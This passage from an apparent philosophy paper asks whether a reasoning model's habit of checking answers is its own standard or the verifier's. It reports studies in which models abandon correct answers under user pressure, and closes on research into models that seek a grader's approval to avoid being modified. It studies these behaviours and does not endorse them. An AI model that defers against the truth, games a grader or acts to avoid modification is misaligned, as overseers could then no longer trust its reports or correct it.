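The model also calculated the 3 and the 11, so a skeptic could rightly say that each, taken alone, is just another thing that seems right to it. But the steps constrain one another. For 5 to pass, the model would have to make a second mistake that happened to make the two sides equal. The trace is also open to inspection, so another person or model can point to the line where the work went wrong, which nobody could do for the castaway's diary.

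This defense covers only some checks. A model that writes "Yes, that's correct" without calculating anything relies only on its impression, though an observer can still show that the answer is wrong. Checking 5 against the faulty expansion doesn't help either. Proofs fall in between, because a general feeling that a proof is sound gives the model little to test, but an objection to a particular step gives it something to examine separately.

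### A standard that came from outside

The fourth condition is a suitable history. Developers largely determined a reasoning model's history by choosing the questions, writing the verifier and running the program that changed the parameters. On this view, the model's standard still belongs to the developers even when the verifier is no longer present.

This objection is mistaken because a standard that came from the verifier can still become the model's own. Its origin explains why the model checks in a certain way, but whether the model owns it depends on how the model can use it now, such as by applying it to new cases and finding errors in its source. A child who learned arithmetic from a teacher's marks may later find a mistake in the teacher's answer key. Similarly, if a key lists 5 and the model checks 5 by substitution and reports that the key is wrong, the model is using a standard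 that no longer depends on the verifier's approval.

Models don't reliably stand by a correct answer when someone disputes it. The models that Laban and colleagues tested lost accuracy when a user claimed that a teacher disagreed. But those were older chat models doing classification tasks, and a model would have better grounds for resisting on a mathematics problem whose answer it could check by substitution. Deference also doesn't always mean that a model lacks its own standard, since teachers are usually right.

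For Coelho Mollo and Millière, history still helps determine what an internal state is about. As with the frog, that history can be ambiguous. If the verifier never made a mistake that affected training, the model's history fits both "correct" and "accepted by the verifier". If the verifier wrongly rejected 1/2 often enough to change the model's verdicts, at least some of the internal states behind those verdicts exist because they tracked acceptance.

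So a verifier's systematic errors can determine which standard training selects, as well as affecting accuracy. The effect may be partial, with the model using the verifier's standard for how to write fractions but a mathematical one for whether two sides of an equation are equal.

### What does a wrong answer cost the model?

After training, a wrong answer seems to have no consequences for the model. Its parameters stay the same, and the error doesn't affect how it handles the next question. A bacterium that keeps swimming away from food may die, but a model that approves a wrong answer loses nothing comparable. On the enactive view and Bickhard's account of where norms come from, this is a strong reason to doubt that the standard the model checks against is its own.

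The best reply uses the enactive idea that habits can be precarious. During training, a habit of checking survives only if it doesn't reduce the model's reward too much. Kou and colleagues taught a small model to write "wait", but further training removed the word completely. So a useful habit of checking could be said to have had its own survival at stake.

But a smoker's habit lasts because smoking creates the craving for the next cigarette, whereas a model's habit of checking lasts because a training program reinforces it. After training, the habit stays in the parameters whether or not it works. The reply shows that checking had to be useful during training, but not that the habit maintains itself. A check can save a solution from failing, but neither the model nor the habit depends on that solution.

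Coelho Mollo and Millière's view doesn't require anything to be at stake for the model, so the objection doesn't apply to it. The objection does keep us from also claiming that being right matters to the model.

A model could have something at stake in its answers without getting closer to the truth. Højmark and colleagues distinguish models that want a grader's approval for its own sake from models that want it to protect something else, for example to avoid being modified. The second kind would have something to lose from a rejected answer. Their experiment can't tell the two kinds apart, so it doesn't show that o3 was the second kind. But a model of that kind would care whether the grader accepted its answer, so it would have a reason to approve 0.5 and reject 1/2 if the grader did.
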